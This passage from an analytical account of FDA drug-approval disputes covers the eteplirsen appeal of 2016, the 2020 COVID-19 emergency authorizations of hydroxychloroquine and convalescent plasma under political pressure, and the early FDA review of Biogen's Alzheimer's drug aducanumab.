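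Two of those papers are the main sources for the dispute. Unger (2016) made the scientific case against approval in *Agency Scientific Dispute*. Borio (2016) told the commissioner how the center had handled the disagreement in *Summary Review*. Luciana Borio was the FDA's acting chief scientist and chaired the board that heard the appeal.

### Less than one percent of normal

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Mutations in a gene on the X chromosome leave muscle cells with little or no dystrophin, a protein thought to protect them from damage when they contract. Fat and collagen gradually replace the muscle. Patients lose the ability to walk and die of heart or respiratory failure between their teens and their thirties. Before eteplirsen, doctors could slow the decline with steroids, but the FDA had approved no drug specifically for the disease.

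Cells read the dystrophin gene in segments called exons. In about 13 percent of Duchenne patients, a mutation shifts how the cell reads the rest of the gene, and skipping exon 51 would correct the shift. Eteplirsen, a weekly infusion, makes the cell skip that exon. This is meant to let the cell build a shortened but partly working dystrophin, like the one found in Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease.

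Sarepta's main evidence came from 12 boys. For 24 weeks, four received 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a week, four received 50 and four received a placebo. All 12 then took the drug for more than four years. Sarepta compared them with untreated boys outside the trial, which was a weak comparison because the disease progresses at such different rates in different boys. The main test was how far a boy could walk in six minutes. The drug showed no effect on this distance at 24 or 48 weeks, and after about three and a half years Unger could not distinguish the treated boys' course from that of the untreated boys.

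That left the surrogate endpoint, dystrophin, and the results depended heavily on how the laboratory measured it. Immunohistochemistry stains thin slices of muscle so that a pathologist can count every fiber that shows any dystrophin, however little. A Western blot measures how much dystrophin the sample contains. In a 2013 article, Sarepta's investigators reported that the drug had raised the share of dystrophin-positive fibers to 23 percent of normal. The FDA asked three pathologists to reread the stored images without knowing which sample was which. They found a nominally significant increase at the lower dose and none at the higher one. Unger called the Western blots from the same period uninterpretable.

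With the FDA's help, Sarepta improved its methods and took new biopsies from 11 of the boys at week 180. Immunohistochemistry now showed the share of dystrophin-positive fibers rising from 1.1 percent to 17.4 percent. But the Western blots showed that the muscle contained on average only 0.93 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin, and no boy reached 3 percent. The drug may not have produced all of it. Sarepta had usable pre-treatment tissue from only three of the boys and filled the gap with samples from six untreated patients. The earlier biopsies also came from a different muscle. If the boys had started at 0.3 percent, about a third of the measured dystrophin would have been present before treatment.

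The best measurement came late, in June 2016, when Sarepta analyzed paired biopsies from 13 boys in Study 301, a second trial that was still unfinished. The biopsies were taken before treatment and after 48 weeks, and CDER staff watched the laboratory work. The twelve usable pairs showed an average dystrophin increase of between 0.22 and 0.32 percent of normal, depending on how the analysts treated values too low to quantify. Eight of the twelve boys gained 0.25 percent or less, and one gained more than 1 percent. The increase was statistically significant, and both Unger and Woodcock accepted it as real.

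### The committee and the months after it

Woodcock told the board that she had leaned toward approval as early as 2014, the year before Sarepta applied. Excitement over the 2013 article, encouragement from the then-commissioner and her own long-held view that the Office of New Drugs was too conservative about accelerated approval had drawn her in. According to Pink Sheet's *Eteplirsen Review Timeline*, the review documents list eight briefings for Woodcock before the application and seven after it. She also had the reviewers join her in between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. Boys with the disease often attended, and a member of the review team, speaking anonymously to the board, described the meetings as "intimidating". Members of the public and of Congress wrote to urge approval, and some of the letters were abusive.

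On April 25, 2016, the FDA took the application to an advisory committee. Reviewers had already made their view clear, with Eric Bastings of the neurology division warning that accelerated approval "cannot be used to compensate for weak or insufficient data" (RAPS, 2016). Woodcock spoke several times at the meeting, arguing that regulators work hard to avoid approving a drug that fails but give little thought to refusing one that works, although patients bear most of the harm from that mistake. She added that accelerated approval means accepting that the agency will sometimes be wrong.

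The committee first voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown an increase in dystrophin reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The six included the consumer representative and both patient representatives, so the other ten members split 7 to 3 against Sarepta. The committee also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not support conventional approval. It could consider only the 12-boy study, because Sarepta had not yet submitted the data from Study 301.

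The two sides also disagreed about the meeting. The anonymous reviewer thought that the emotion of the day had made members forget the legal standard, and said that Woodcock had asked for an unusually long public hearing, while the reviewers had asked for a second day and had not got one. Woodcock blamed the reviewers for asking confusing questions and playing down what the patients said.

On May 4, before seeing even a draft of their written reviews, Woodcock told the reviewers that she had reached a different conclusion. At the end of the month she showed them a draft decision based mainly on the 12-boy study. Unger, Jenkins and Robert Temple, a deputy center director, urged her to wait for the Study 301 biopsies, and she did. On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to grant accelerated approval within four business days if the company showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin.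 The biopsy results disappointed her too, and the four days passed without an approval. But on July 6 she told the reviewers that her position had not changed, and on July 14 she signed her decision.

### The argument over "reasonably likely"

Unger and Woodcock agreed on most of what the law required. Both accepted that Duchenne was a serious, rare disease with no approved treatment, that dystrophin was a sensible surrogate, and that eteplirsen raised it a little. They disagreed over whether such a small increase was "reasonably likely" to help a patient, a phrase that neither the statute nor the regulations define.

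BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reported that Unger thought patients would need around 10 percent of normal dystrophin to benefit. In his appeal he argued that Woodcock had to explain why a near-zero amount was likely to help, and that she had shown only that it might help some patients. He found no correlation in Sarepta's data between a boy's dystrophin level and how the boy fared. He could not rely on published studies either, because laboratories measured dystrophin differently and their numbers were not comparable with Sarepta's. He also thought the dose was too low. In animals, much higher doses produced far more exon skipping, and the reviewers wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 milligrams per kilogram a week. He was troubled by the idea of approving a probably inadequate dose for a fatal disease, since patients might give up other therapies for it.

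Woodcock rejected the 10 percent threshold. She told the committee that nobody had established a minimum because no drug had raised dystrophin before. She found the published attempts to link dystrophin levels with symptoms unreliable, partly because of poor assays and subjective clinical assessments, and concluded that amounts anywhere between undetectable and 10 percent were likely to matter. She also gave less weight to averages than the reviewers did. Some boys had responded more than others, with two reaching between 2 and 3 percent at week 180, and she did not expect every patient to respond. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* quotes her grounds for flexibility: a fatal disease in children, a small subset of an already rare condition, no available therapy and a drug that had so far been relatively safe.

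Her strongest point was that a regulator cannot demand proof of a threshold that no one could yet have measured. The step from there to approval was the weakest part of her argument. If the studies linking dystrophin to symptoms were too unreliable to support Unger's 10 percent threshold, they were also a poor basis for saying that 0.3 percent would probably help. That left her with the plausible biological reasoning that some dystrophin is better than almost none, and with what she described to the board as her own "medical/scientific judgment".

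One of her reasons was financial. She told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and the similar drugs it was developing.

### What the board found

Unger filed his appeal on July 18. CDER's ombudsman had concluded that the ordinary route up the management chain did not fit a dispute with the center director herself. The only other route inside the center was an expert panel (the forerunner of today's Procedure C), which would have reported to Woodcock. She and Unger agreed to skip it, and Unger thought it pointless because she had made up her mind.

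The Agency Scientific Dispute Process Review Board interviewed Unger, Woodcock, the ombudsman and the anonymous reviewer, and reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf, on August 8. It sided with the center on the process, finding that Unger had had an adequate opportunity to make his case, as he conceded, and that Woodcock knew the evidence against her position thoroughly. The board advised Califf not to send the decision back.

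The board nonetheless sharply criticized the way she had handled the decision. Reviews normally start with the staff and move up, but the director had pushed for an outcome from the top almost from the beginning. She announced her decision on May 4, before reading the reviews. She then allowed little time for comment on the Study 301 data and on her own draft, which contained arguments that some reviewers had never seen. In the final version she wrote that she had read Unger's decision memorandum, which he did not finish until two days later. (She told the board that she already knew his views.) The board feared that all this had "chilled scientific debate", and the response to her draft supports this. Only three people commented, and only Jenkins engaged with her conclusions. The anonymous reviewer knew the literature on dystrophin well but kept quiet because the decision already seemed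 final.

Borio and her colleagues also saw a gap in the rules. The agency-level appeal covers only process because it assumes that someone in the center has already reviewed the science, but here only Woodcock had done so, and she "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board therefore went beyond its remit and urged Califf either to review the science himself or to give the question to a panel of experts, including some from other FDA centers. Writing for herself, Borio added that the data did not support approval. Weekly infusions can mean an implanted catheter for a child who would not otherwise need one, and she worried that approval on such thin evidence would discourage other companies from developing something better.

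### Why Califf deferred

Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Unger and Borio objected to a draft of Califf's decision. Jenkins sent Califf a memo attacking Woodcock's handling of the case. On September 14 Unger wrote to Califf that there was "no scientific basis" for the "reasonably likely" finding, as quoted in BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. Califf deferred to Woodcock on September 16, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19.

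In the passages BioPharma Dive quotes, Califf reasoned that a commissioner should overrule a center director only if the available data could not support the director's decision. He considered the science here uncertain enough to make this a matter of expert judgment, and he did not think he had expertise that the people already involved lacked. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reported a further reason he gave that November, that he did not think a political appointee "should be delving into individual product decisions". Sebelius had taken the opposite view of her own role five years earlier.

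So Califf asked only whether Woodcock's answer was supportable, not whether three parts in a thousand was reasonably likely to help anyone. Because "reasonably likely" had no definition and there was no known threshold, almost any measurable increase would have passed. His worry about political appointees explains why he would not substitute his judgment for hers, but he could have avoided doing so by convening the panel, and he did not. A panel would have taken time, though, and the agency was already more than three months past its target date of May 26. In July, specialists at UCLA (2016) had written to Woodcock about their concern over the delay.

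Califf did look into Woodcock's conduct and cleared her. He found that she had not given in to outside pressure and that her involvement was not unusual given her hands-on style. He was judging her against her own usual practice, whereas the board, whose members included ombudsmen from other centers, had compared her with other center directors. Her remark about Sarepta's finances "troubled" him, so he asked her about it and accepted that she had based her decision on the science.

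### The public record and the precedent

The appeal delayed the approval by about two months but did not change the outcome. It did produce a public record without the investigation and lawsuit that Plan B had needed, because the FDA released the board's report, the appeal and the commissioner's decision along with the approval. Unger's most useful achievement came before the appeal, when he and his colleagues persuaded Woodcock to wait for Study 301. Otherwise she would have approved the drug based on biopsies that the reviewers did not trust, and nobody would have known how small the effect was.

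In his decision, Califf also called for the 2013 article to be corrected or retracted. The journal's editor forwarded a draft erratum that November. Unger rejected it because it replaced one table but left the text and conclusions unchanged, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA’s Criticism Uncovered*. The lead author, Jerry Mendell, maintained that the issue was a difference in methods, not an error.

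Borio noted that at least two members of the review team had left or were leaving after the review, and the Lincoln Daily News reported that the lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, had recently quit. Unger stayed, and he soon had to deal with the precedent he had warned about.

In 2019 his office had to decide on golodirsen, a Sarepta drug that targets exon 53 as eteplirsen targets exon 51. He objected to relying on the same unvalidated surrogate for a drug that also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage, and the FDA sent Sarepta a complete response letter. Sarepta appealed. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Peter Stein, who had succeeded Jenkins, granted the appeal but also drew attention to the company's failure to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. Sarepta thus got an official to reconsider the decision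 itself, as Unger had asked for in 2016 without success. The FDA approved golodirsen that year and a third drug, casimersen, for exon 45, in 2021.

### The confirmatory trials

Sarepta tested golodirsen and casimersen in a single confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, which randomly assigned 225 patients aged 6 to 13 to a drug or a placebo. It was a far better experiment than the one behind eteplirsen, but it took nine years. Less than a year before the results, Sarepta changed the main measure from the six-minute walk to how fast a boy climbs four steps, as Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* noted.

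In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its goal. After 96 weeks the treated boys climbed 0.06 steps per second faster than those on placebo, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). The P value was 0.309, meaning that drugs with no effect would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The main secondary measures of function showed no significant benefit either. Sarepta says that dystrophin did rise in the treated boys, which counts against Woodcock's argument because a large randomized trial could not show that they were better off despite the rise in the surrogate. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because it could have missed a small benefit in a disease this variable, and because it tested casimersen and golodirsen rather than eteplirsen.

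Sarepta blames the COVID-19 pandemic for part of the failure. When it reanalyzed the data without 23 participants, the gap grew to 0.12 steps per second with a P value of 0.050, according to BriefGlance's *Sarepta Seeks Traditional FDA Approval for DMD Therapies Amid Conflicting Trial Data*. This is weak evidence, because the company chose the analysis after seeing the results and the P value is exactly at the conventional threshold. Sarepta also cites studies of patients in ordinary care, one of which associates golodirsen with a 7.5-year delay in needing ventilation at night. The reviewers objected to this kind of comparison in 2016 because treated and untreated patients may differ in ways unrelated to the drug.

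The FDA could have moved to withdraw both drugs, but it accepted Sarepta's applications to convert their accelerated approvals into full ones and is due to decide by February 28, 2027. Sarepta (2026) reported $240.3 million in revenue from its three exon-skipping drugs for the third quarter of 2026. Woodcock was right that an approval would keep the company and its pipeline going. Borio's fear that it would deter competitors has not wholly come true. Dyne Therapeutics expects an FDA decision on its own exon 51 drug by January 21, 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s new CEO confident in clinical execution as DMD competitors close in*.

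Eteplirsen's own confirmatory trial, MIS51ON, has taken even longer to produce an answer. It tests doses of 100 and 200 milligrams per kilogram, and only the higher one reaches the minimum the reviewers had recommended. Its second part uses the approved dose of 30 as a comparator. The trade site NeurologyLive had expected the trial to finish toward the end of 2024, but the copy of its registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen* still listed it as active in May 2025. If the higher dose works better than the approved one, doctors will still not know whether the dose Woodcock approved has any effect. In June 2026, almost ten years after her decision, the drug was still on the market under accelerated approval.

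## Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, 2020: emergency authorizations under political pressure

In 2020 the FDA granted emergency use authorizations (EUAs), which temporarily permit use in a declared emergency, to two COVID-19 treatments that President Trump had publicly pressed for. The agency's memoranda explaining these decisions record no dissent, whereas the eteplirsen dispute produced a signed dissent, an appeal and a written ruling from the commissioner. The first authorization, for the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, lasted eleven weeks. The second, for plasma from recovered patients, lasted much longer, but the FDA narrowed it as trial results came in.

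### Hydroxychloroquine and the request of March 28

Doctors had long prescribed hydroxychloroquine for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 19, 2020, with FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn standing beside him, Trump told reporters that it "could be a game changer" against COVID-19. Two days later he demanded on Twitter that it go into use "IMMEDIATELY". Much of what outsiders know about the following months comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which obtained internal messages and interviewed Hahn. Democrats led the panel (Associated Press, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022), so its conclusions are those of one party, but it quotes the documents at length.

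On March 18 the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Hahn and another official to make sure they were looking at both drugs, after the Fox News host Laura Ingraham named a manufacturer on her show. On the morning of March 28, the White House coronavirus coordinator, Deborah Birx, forwarded Hahn an email in which the television doctor Mehmet Oz praised a small French study. She added, "We should talk." The FDA issued the authorization that day. None of these messages contains an order to authorize the drugs or shows what the FDA's own scientists were advising.

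By the FDA's later account, the evidence was thin. Chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine had both acted against the virus in laboratory cultures. A brief report on 100 patients in China claimed that those on chloroquine improved more than a comparison group, but it did not describe that group. French researchers had given hydroxychloroquine to 20 patients, some of whom also took the antibiotic azithromycin. After six days they found less virus in these patients than in untreated ones, but they had not assigned the treatment at random. The FDA reasoned that less virus might mean less illness, and it knew the drugs' side effects well from other uses. It limited the authorization to hospitalized adults and adolescents who could not join a clinical trial.

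The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department agency that develops drugs for emergencies, asked for the authorization on March 28 and got it the same day. BARDA's director, Rick Bright, later filed a whistleblower complaint. According to Courthouse News, Bright alleged that the department's general counsel had directed BARDA in March to set up a protocol for much wider access, with an Oracle app in which patients would enter their symptoms instead of seeing a doctor. By Bright's account, reported by BioPharma Dive, he then worked with Janet Woodcock, still the head of the FDA's drug center, to get an alternative authorization that kept the drugs inside hospitals. He also claimed that Hahn had favored sending hydroxychloroquine to pharmacies across the country, according to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Said To Have Guided Hydroxychloroquine EUA In 'Brokered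 Compromise'*.

The public record supports only part of Bright's account. According to WHYY's *Whistleblower*, a department spokeswoman answered that Bright himself had requested the authorization. The FDA's papers confirm that his agency requested it, and the restriction to hospitals is consistent with his explanation for the request. The general counsel's directive and Hahn's view on pharmacies are still allegations. Bright also objected that some of the imported pills came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the pills, according to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). By then the department had transferred Bright to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and he was trying to get his old job back.

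No one formally overruled anyone else. If Bright's account is accurate, he and Woodcock gave in on authorizing the drugs but got their way on who could take them.

### The revocation and the campaign to undo it

In mid-April Hahn's principal deputy, Amy Abernethy, texted him about a study that suggested chloroquine might be unsafe. On April 24 the FDA warned against using either drug outside hospitals and clinical trials because of the risk of heart rhythm problems.

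In May, FDA pharmacologists re-examined the laboratory studies behind the authorization. The researchers had measured the drug concentration in culture fluid needed to stop the virus and compared it with the much higher concentration in lung tissue, where the drug builds up inside cells. The FDA reviewers thought the right comparison was with the free drug outside the cells. On that basis, the authorized doses fell well short of an effective concentration, and a large enough dose would have been too toxic. The reviewers based this objection largely on papers the FDA had already used in March.

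The strongest evidence came from RECOVERY, a randomized trial that Oxford University ran in British hospitals. Within 28 days, 25.7 percent of the 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 23.5 percent of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.10), but the investigators concluded that the data ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths.

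The FDA learned very little from the emergency use. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, but nobody knew how many had reached hospitals. By then the government had received outcome reports on 1,763 patients, with no comparison group. On June 15 BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorization, and the FDA's chief scientist, Denise Hinton, signed the revocation that day.

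The evidence of political pressure is strongest for the weeks that followed. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wanted hydroxychloroquine authorized again, including for patients outside hospitals. Steven Hatfill, a physician who worked for him as a volunteer, drafted a new request and arranged for the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it. In an email that the Select Subcommittee published, Hatfill told a cardiologist there to "NEVER mention the White House together with my name". Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro's pressure on him over the drug had probably been inappropriate. The FDA rejected the request around August 10.

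### Plasma on the eve of the convention

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and doctors give it to patients hoping its antibodies will fight the same virus. In April, the Mayo Clinic began running a federally funded national program that supplied plasma to hospitalized COVID-19 patients, and more than 90,000 had enrolled by mid-August. Because the program was meant to provide access, everyone in it could get plasma, and there was no untreated group for comparison.

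On August 12 the health department's preparedness office, BARDA's parent, asked the FDA for an authorization. NIH officials objected that the data on effectiveness were insufficient, and the decision stalled. Hahn told the subcommittee that Francis Collins, the NIH director, had told him that Trump expressed "dismay over NIH potentially putting up roadblocks". Hahn was recalling a secondhand account, but it fits Trump's public remarks. On August 22 Trump accused the "deep state, or whoever, over at the FDA" of making it hard to test vaccines and treatments to delay results until after the November election. *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (FactCheck.org, 2020) found no evidence for this accusation.

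Hahn phoned the president the same day and told him the FDA was near a decision or had already made one. Hahn's chief of staff then texted political appointees at the department that Trump had made "a lot of false remarks with Hahn" about the action, and that someone needed to get his talking points right. On August 23, the department amended its request, the FDA granted it, and the White House called a press conference. The Republican National Convention opened the next day.

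The FDA's review of convalescent plasma favored authorization. The *Clinical Memorandum* (2020), from which the agency removed the reviewer's name, covers two small randomized trials, in China and the Netherlands. Both stopped early, and neither showed a statistically significant benefit. The main evidence came from the Mayo program, where analysts compared patients who received plasma with high antibody levels to patients who received plasma with lower levels. The FDA's biologics center, CBER, did part of this analysis.

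Across all patients, seven-day survival did not differ between those given stronger plasma and those given weaker plasma. Among patients not on a ventilator, 11 percent died after stronger plasma and 14 percent after weaker plasma. Among those who were also under 80 and within 72 hours of diagnosis, the figures were 6.3 and 11.3 percent. This last subgroup was post-hoc, meaning the analysts had not planned to examine it. Researchers who test enough subgroups will find an impressive difference in one of them by chance.

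The reviewer argued that higher survival among patients who received more antibodies was a sign that the antibodies worked. Most doctors were probably not steering the stronger plasma to healthier patients, because the program did not require measuring antibody levels in the plasma before a transfusion. But patients who joined later were younger and healthier and also received stronger plasma, according to a Johns Hopkins review quoted by FactCheck.org. Comparing strong plasma with weak plasma also could not show whether either was better than none.

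### Thirty-five in a hundred

At the press conference, Hahn said that the patients who did best on plasma had shown "a 35% improvement in survival", and that if 100 people were sick with COVID-19, "35 would have been saved because of the administration of plasma."

The figure matches one in the Mayo researchers' preprint. Within seven days, 13.7 percent of patients given the weakest plasma had died, compared with 8.9 percent of those given the strongest.

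- The absolute reduction is 13.7 − 8.9 = 4.8 deaths per 100 patients.
- The relative reduction is 4.8 ÷ 13.7 = 0.35, or 35 percent.

Hahn applied a 35 percent reduction in deaths to all patients, claiming 35 lives saved per 100 when the correct number was about 5. Saving 35 was impossible on these data, because fewer than 14 patients in 100 died even in the worse group. He was also wrong to call the 35 percent an "improvement in survival." Survival was 86.3 percent in the worse group and 91.1 percent in the better one, a relative gain of less than 6 percent. Both groups had received plasma, so the difference between them could not show the benefit of giving it.

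It is still unclear which analysis he had in mind. The FDA told the *New York Times* that the number came from a graph of 30-day survival in its own file. The newspaper estimated from the graph that 76 percent of patients survived after strong plasma and 63 percent after weak plasma. One of the Mayo study's senior authors told the newspaper that he didn't know where the number came from.

| Strong plasma compared with weak plasma | Deaths per 100, weak | Deaths per 100, strong | Fewer deaths per 100 | Relative reduction |
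|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo preprint, 7 days | 13.7 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 35% |
| FDA memorandum, patients not on a ventilator, 7 days | 14 | 11 | 3 | 21% |
| FDA memorandum, post-hoc subgroup, 7 days | 11.3 | 6.3 | 5 | 44% |
| Same kind of subgroup, 30 days, estimated from the graph | 37 | 24 | 13 | 35% |

Even in the most favorable of these comparisons, which used a subgroup chosen after the fact, plasma with high antibody levels would have saved 13 more patients in 100 than plasma with low levels.

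The next day, Hahn wrote on Twitter that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described a relative reduction in risk, not an absolute one. He told the subcommittee that he had not cleared the apology through the administration's normal channels. The apology corrected the arithmetic but did not address the larger problem, the lack of an untreated group. Trump had already told the country that plasma had been "proven to reduce mortality by 35%".

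The authorization was easier to defend than the way Hahn and Trump announced it. Scott Gottlieb, Trump's first FDA commissioner, thought the data met the standard for emergency use, though he wanted better studies. The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel (2020), which advises doctors on behalf of the NIH, reviewed the same FDA analyses and on September 1 found too little data to recommend for or against plasma. David Boulware, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, worried that patients who had heard the 35 percent claim would refuse to join trials in which they might not get plasma.

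In February 2021, the FDA reissued its authorization of convalescent plasma and limited it to plasma with high antibody levels (FDA, 2021). FDA reviewers later found that most large randomized trials had shown no benefit in hospitalized patients with normal immune systems, and the agency decided to revise the authorization's scope again.

### Why "may be effective" hides disagreement

The EUA standard is even lower than the phrase "may be effective" suggests. The FDA needs only to find it "reasonable to believe" that a product may be effective, and the evidence has to include controlled trials only "if available". In the eteplirsen dispute, Ellis Unger could at least argue that a tiny increase in dystrophin was not "reasonably likely" to help patients. A reviewer who opposes an EUA has to argue that it is unreasonable to believe the product might work, which is hard for almost any treatment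 with a plausible mechanism and a few encouraging reports.

In the plasma review, the FDA found no sign that stronger plasma helped patients on ventilators. The reviewer still included these patients because the data did not rule out a benefit. The reviewer also accepted weaker plasma and left doctors to decide whether to use it. Under the ordinary approval standard, both gaps in the evidence would have counted against the product.

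Under a standard this low, officials can grant or refuse an authorization without contradicting their reviewers. A reviewer can honestly write that plasma may be effective while thinking that the agency should wait for a trial. The law requires a finding only on the first point, so the agency's leaders decide the timing. The decision also starts near the top, so there is often no lower official's decision to reverse. The scientists who did object to plasma worked at the NIH, so they could not use the FDA's dispute procedures, which are for its own employees.

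The evidence of pressure in 2020 is much stronger than the evidence of an override. Mezher (2021), in *Trump HHS advisor pressured FDA, says House subcommittee*, described nearly 100 pages of emails about an official who pushed for both authorizations. Hahn's interview and his chief of staff's texts show that the president was impatient and that Hahn was reporting to him the day before the plasma decision. Neither source shows that the reviewer would have decided differently, or that the FDA would have waited, without the president's involvement.

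Hahn's FDA refused hydroxychloroquine and authorized plasma within two weeks of each other, while the White House pressed it to authorize both. The most obvious difference is that by August the agency had RECOVERY, a large randomized trial of hydroxychloroquine that measured deaths. Navarro could insist that the drug met the standard, but he had to argue against that trial. Plasma had only two small, unfinished trials, which could neither support nor refute the claims made for it.

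### The memo on who signs rules

In a memo dated September 15, 2020, Azar reserved to himself the authority to sign any departmental rule that would normally require public notice and comment, and rescinded earlier delegations of that power, including the FDA's. The memo became public five days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Secretary to Sign All Rules in Bid to Stem Litigation* (2020), the department explained that companies and others had challenged some of its rules in court on the ground that the wrong official had signed them. In a statement quoted by Health Policy Watch, it called the change "housekeeping", saying the secretary already approved every regulation and would now sign each one too. Gottlieb called the memo "the wrong move at the wrong time", according to FDAnews.

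The memo did not cover decisions on individual products, such as approvals and EUAs, because they are not rules of this kind. The department said that Azar's signature would not add further review. Critics had reason to be suspicious, since the White House was then holding up the FDA's guidance on vaccine authorizations, but the memo gave Azar no new power over a vaccine.

Azar took back the FDA's power to issue rules in a single internal memo, without asking Congress or the public. This weakened one of the arguments Judge Edward Korman had used in the Plan B case. Korman doubted that a secretary could overrule the commissioner on a drug, partly because the secretary had reserved no such right in the delegation. A secretary who wanted to reserve product decisions could try the same method as Azar.

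Azar's successor, Xavier Becerra, revoked the memo as it applied to the FDA on August 30, 2021, and restored the agency's earlier delegations. The Federal Register notice *Food and Drug Administration; Delegation of Authority* (2021) again let the commissioner issue all of the agency's regulations. But Becerra kept the right to approve most regulations that set procedures for a whole class of products or that raise "highly significant public issues" about the quality, availability, marketability or cost of a product. Outsiders cannot enforce this requirement in court, and the notice treats any regulation the FDA issues without the secretary's approval as one that never needed it.

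## Aducanumab, 2020–2024, and a 2026 contrast: when the advisory committee is rejected and when it is followed

In the summer of 2020, the FDA's drug center, CDER, began reviewing aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. CDER's neurologists wanted to approve it, but its statisticians did not. An advisory committee agreed with the statisticians, but in June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on a ground the committee had not discussed. In 2026, FDA reviewers opposed a melanoma therapy from Replimune, but a different advisory committee supported it, and the FDA followed the committee.

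### Two identical trials, two results

Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory and the ability to live independently. Patients' brains contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid. Aducanumab, an antibody given by infusion, binds to these plaques. Brain scans clearly showed that the drug removed them, but researchers disagreed about whether that helped patients.

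Biogen tested aducanumab in two trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. Each randomly assigned more than 1,600 patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main measure was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale of memory, judgment and daily functioning, with higher scores being worse. An independent committee then ran a futility analysis, which estimates whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of success. Using data up to December 2018 from about half the patients, the committee concluded that both trials would probably fail. Biogen stopped them on March 21, 2019.

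Investigators had kept collecting data during those three months, without knowing who was getting the drug, and the larger dataset gave a different result. In Study 302, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less than patients on placebo, a statistically significant slowing of about 22 percent. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo (P = 0.83). The futility analysis had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials, so the poor results in Study 301 had also lowered the forecast for Study 302.

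Even Study 302 had weaknesses. The fullest record of how FDA officials weighed them is in the minutes of an internal council, which the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). Some council members thought the effect small. Others worried about unblinding, because the high dose often caused swelling or small bleeds in the brain, and patients who had them could guess that they were on the drug. The neurologists replied that any change on the scale is meaningful to patients. They also pointed to a separate measure of daily activities, on which the drug's effect was 40 percent, and to an analysis in which patients with and without the brain abnormalities had similar results.

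### Explaining the failed trial

In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's work on neurology drugs, met Biogen's head of research at a conference in Philadelphia, heard about the new findings and suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on June 14, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together. The FDA's neurologists set out five possible conclusions:

1. The drug did not work.
2. Study 302 showed that it worked and Study 301 supported this, which would justify full approval.
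3. Study 302 showed that it worked and the FDA could explain away Study 301, which would also justify full approval.
4. The drug's effect on amyloid justified accelerated approval.
5. Biogen needed to run another trial.

Dunn thought Study 302 might be "a home run". Over the next year the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, both then led by Democrats. The exact number is unknown because the FDA did not keep complete records.

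The neurologists attributed the failure of Study 301 mainly to dosing. About two-thirds of Alzheimer's patients carry a gene variant, APOE ε4, that raises the risk of the brain abnormalities, so Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 milligrams per kilogram. It later amended the protocol to allow them the full 10. By then Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients than the other trial, so fewer of its carriers received a long run of full doses. Analysts compared patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted full doses with similar patients on placebo, and the drug's benefit looked about the same in both trials. The neurologists added that the high-dose group of Study 301 happened to include a few patients whose disease progressed unusually fast.

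Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, and his colleagues disputed each step. Among patients who joined Study 302 after the amendment, which let carriers receive the full high dose, those on the low dose did better, the opposite of what would be expected if more drug produced more benefit. Patients without the gene variant, who had received full doses throughout, generally benefited less than carriers. Removing three of the four fast-progressing patients from Study 301 did not change its result. The neurologists answered that the trial was sensitive to outliers over a range of cutoffs.

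The statisticians objected more fundamentally to the method. A trial assigns patients at random so that the groups differ only in their treatment. Patients who stay on a drug long enough to receive eight uninterrupted full doses may differ in other ways from those who stop, and matching them with selected placebo patients corrects only for the differences the analysts measured. The dose explanation was plausible, but the analysts reached it after seeing the results, and only a new trial could test it.

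The neurologists and statisticians also worked apart. In September 2019 Massie told a meeting of FDA statisticians that the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. The neurologists reviewing the drug were not there. The next month the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed toward full approval. Around then, the neurologists stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group's meetings, although the statisticians still attended the formal meetings with Biogen and stated their reservations there.

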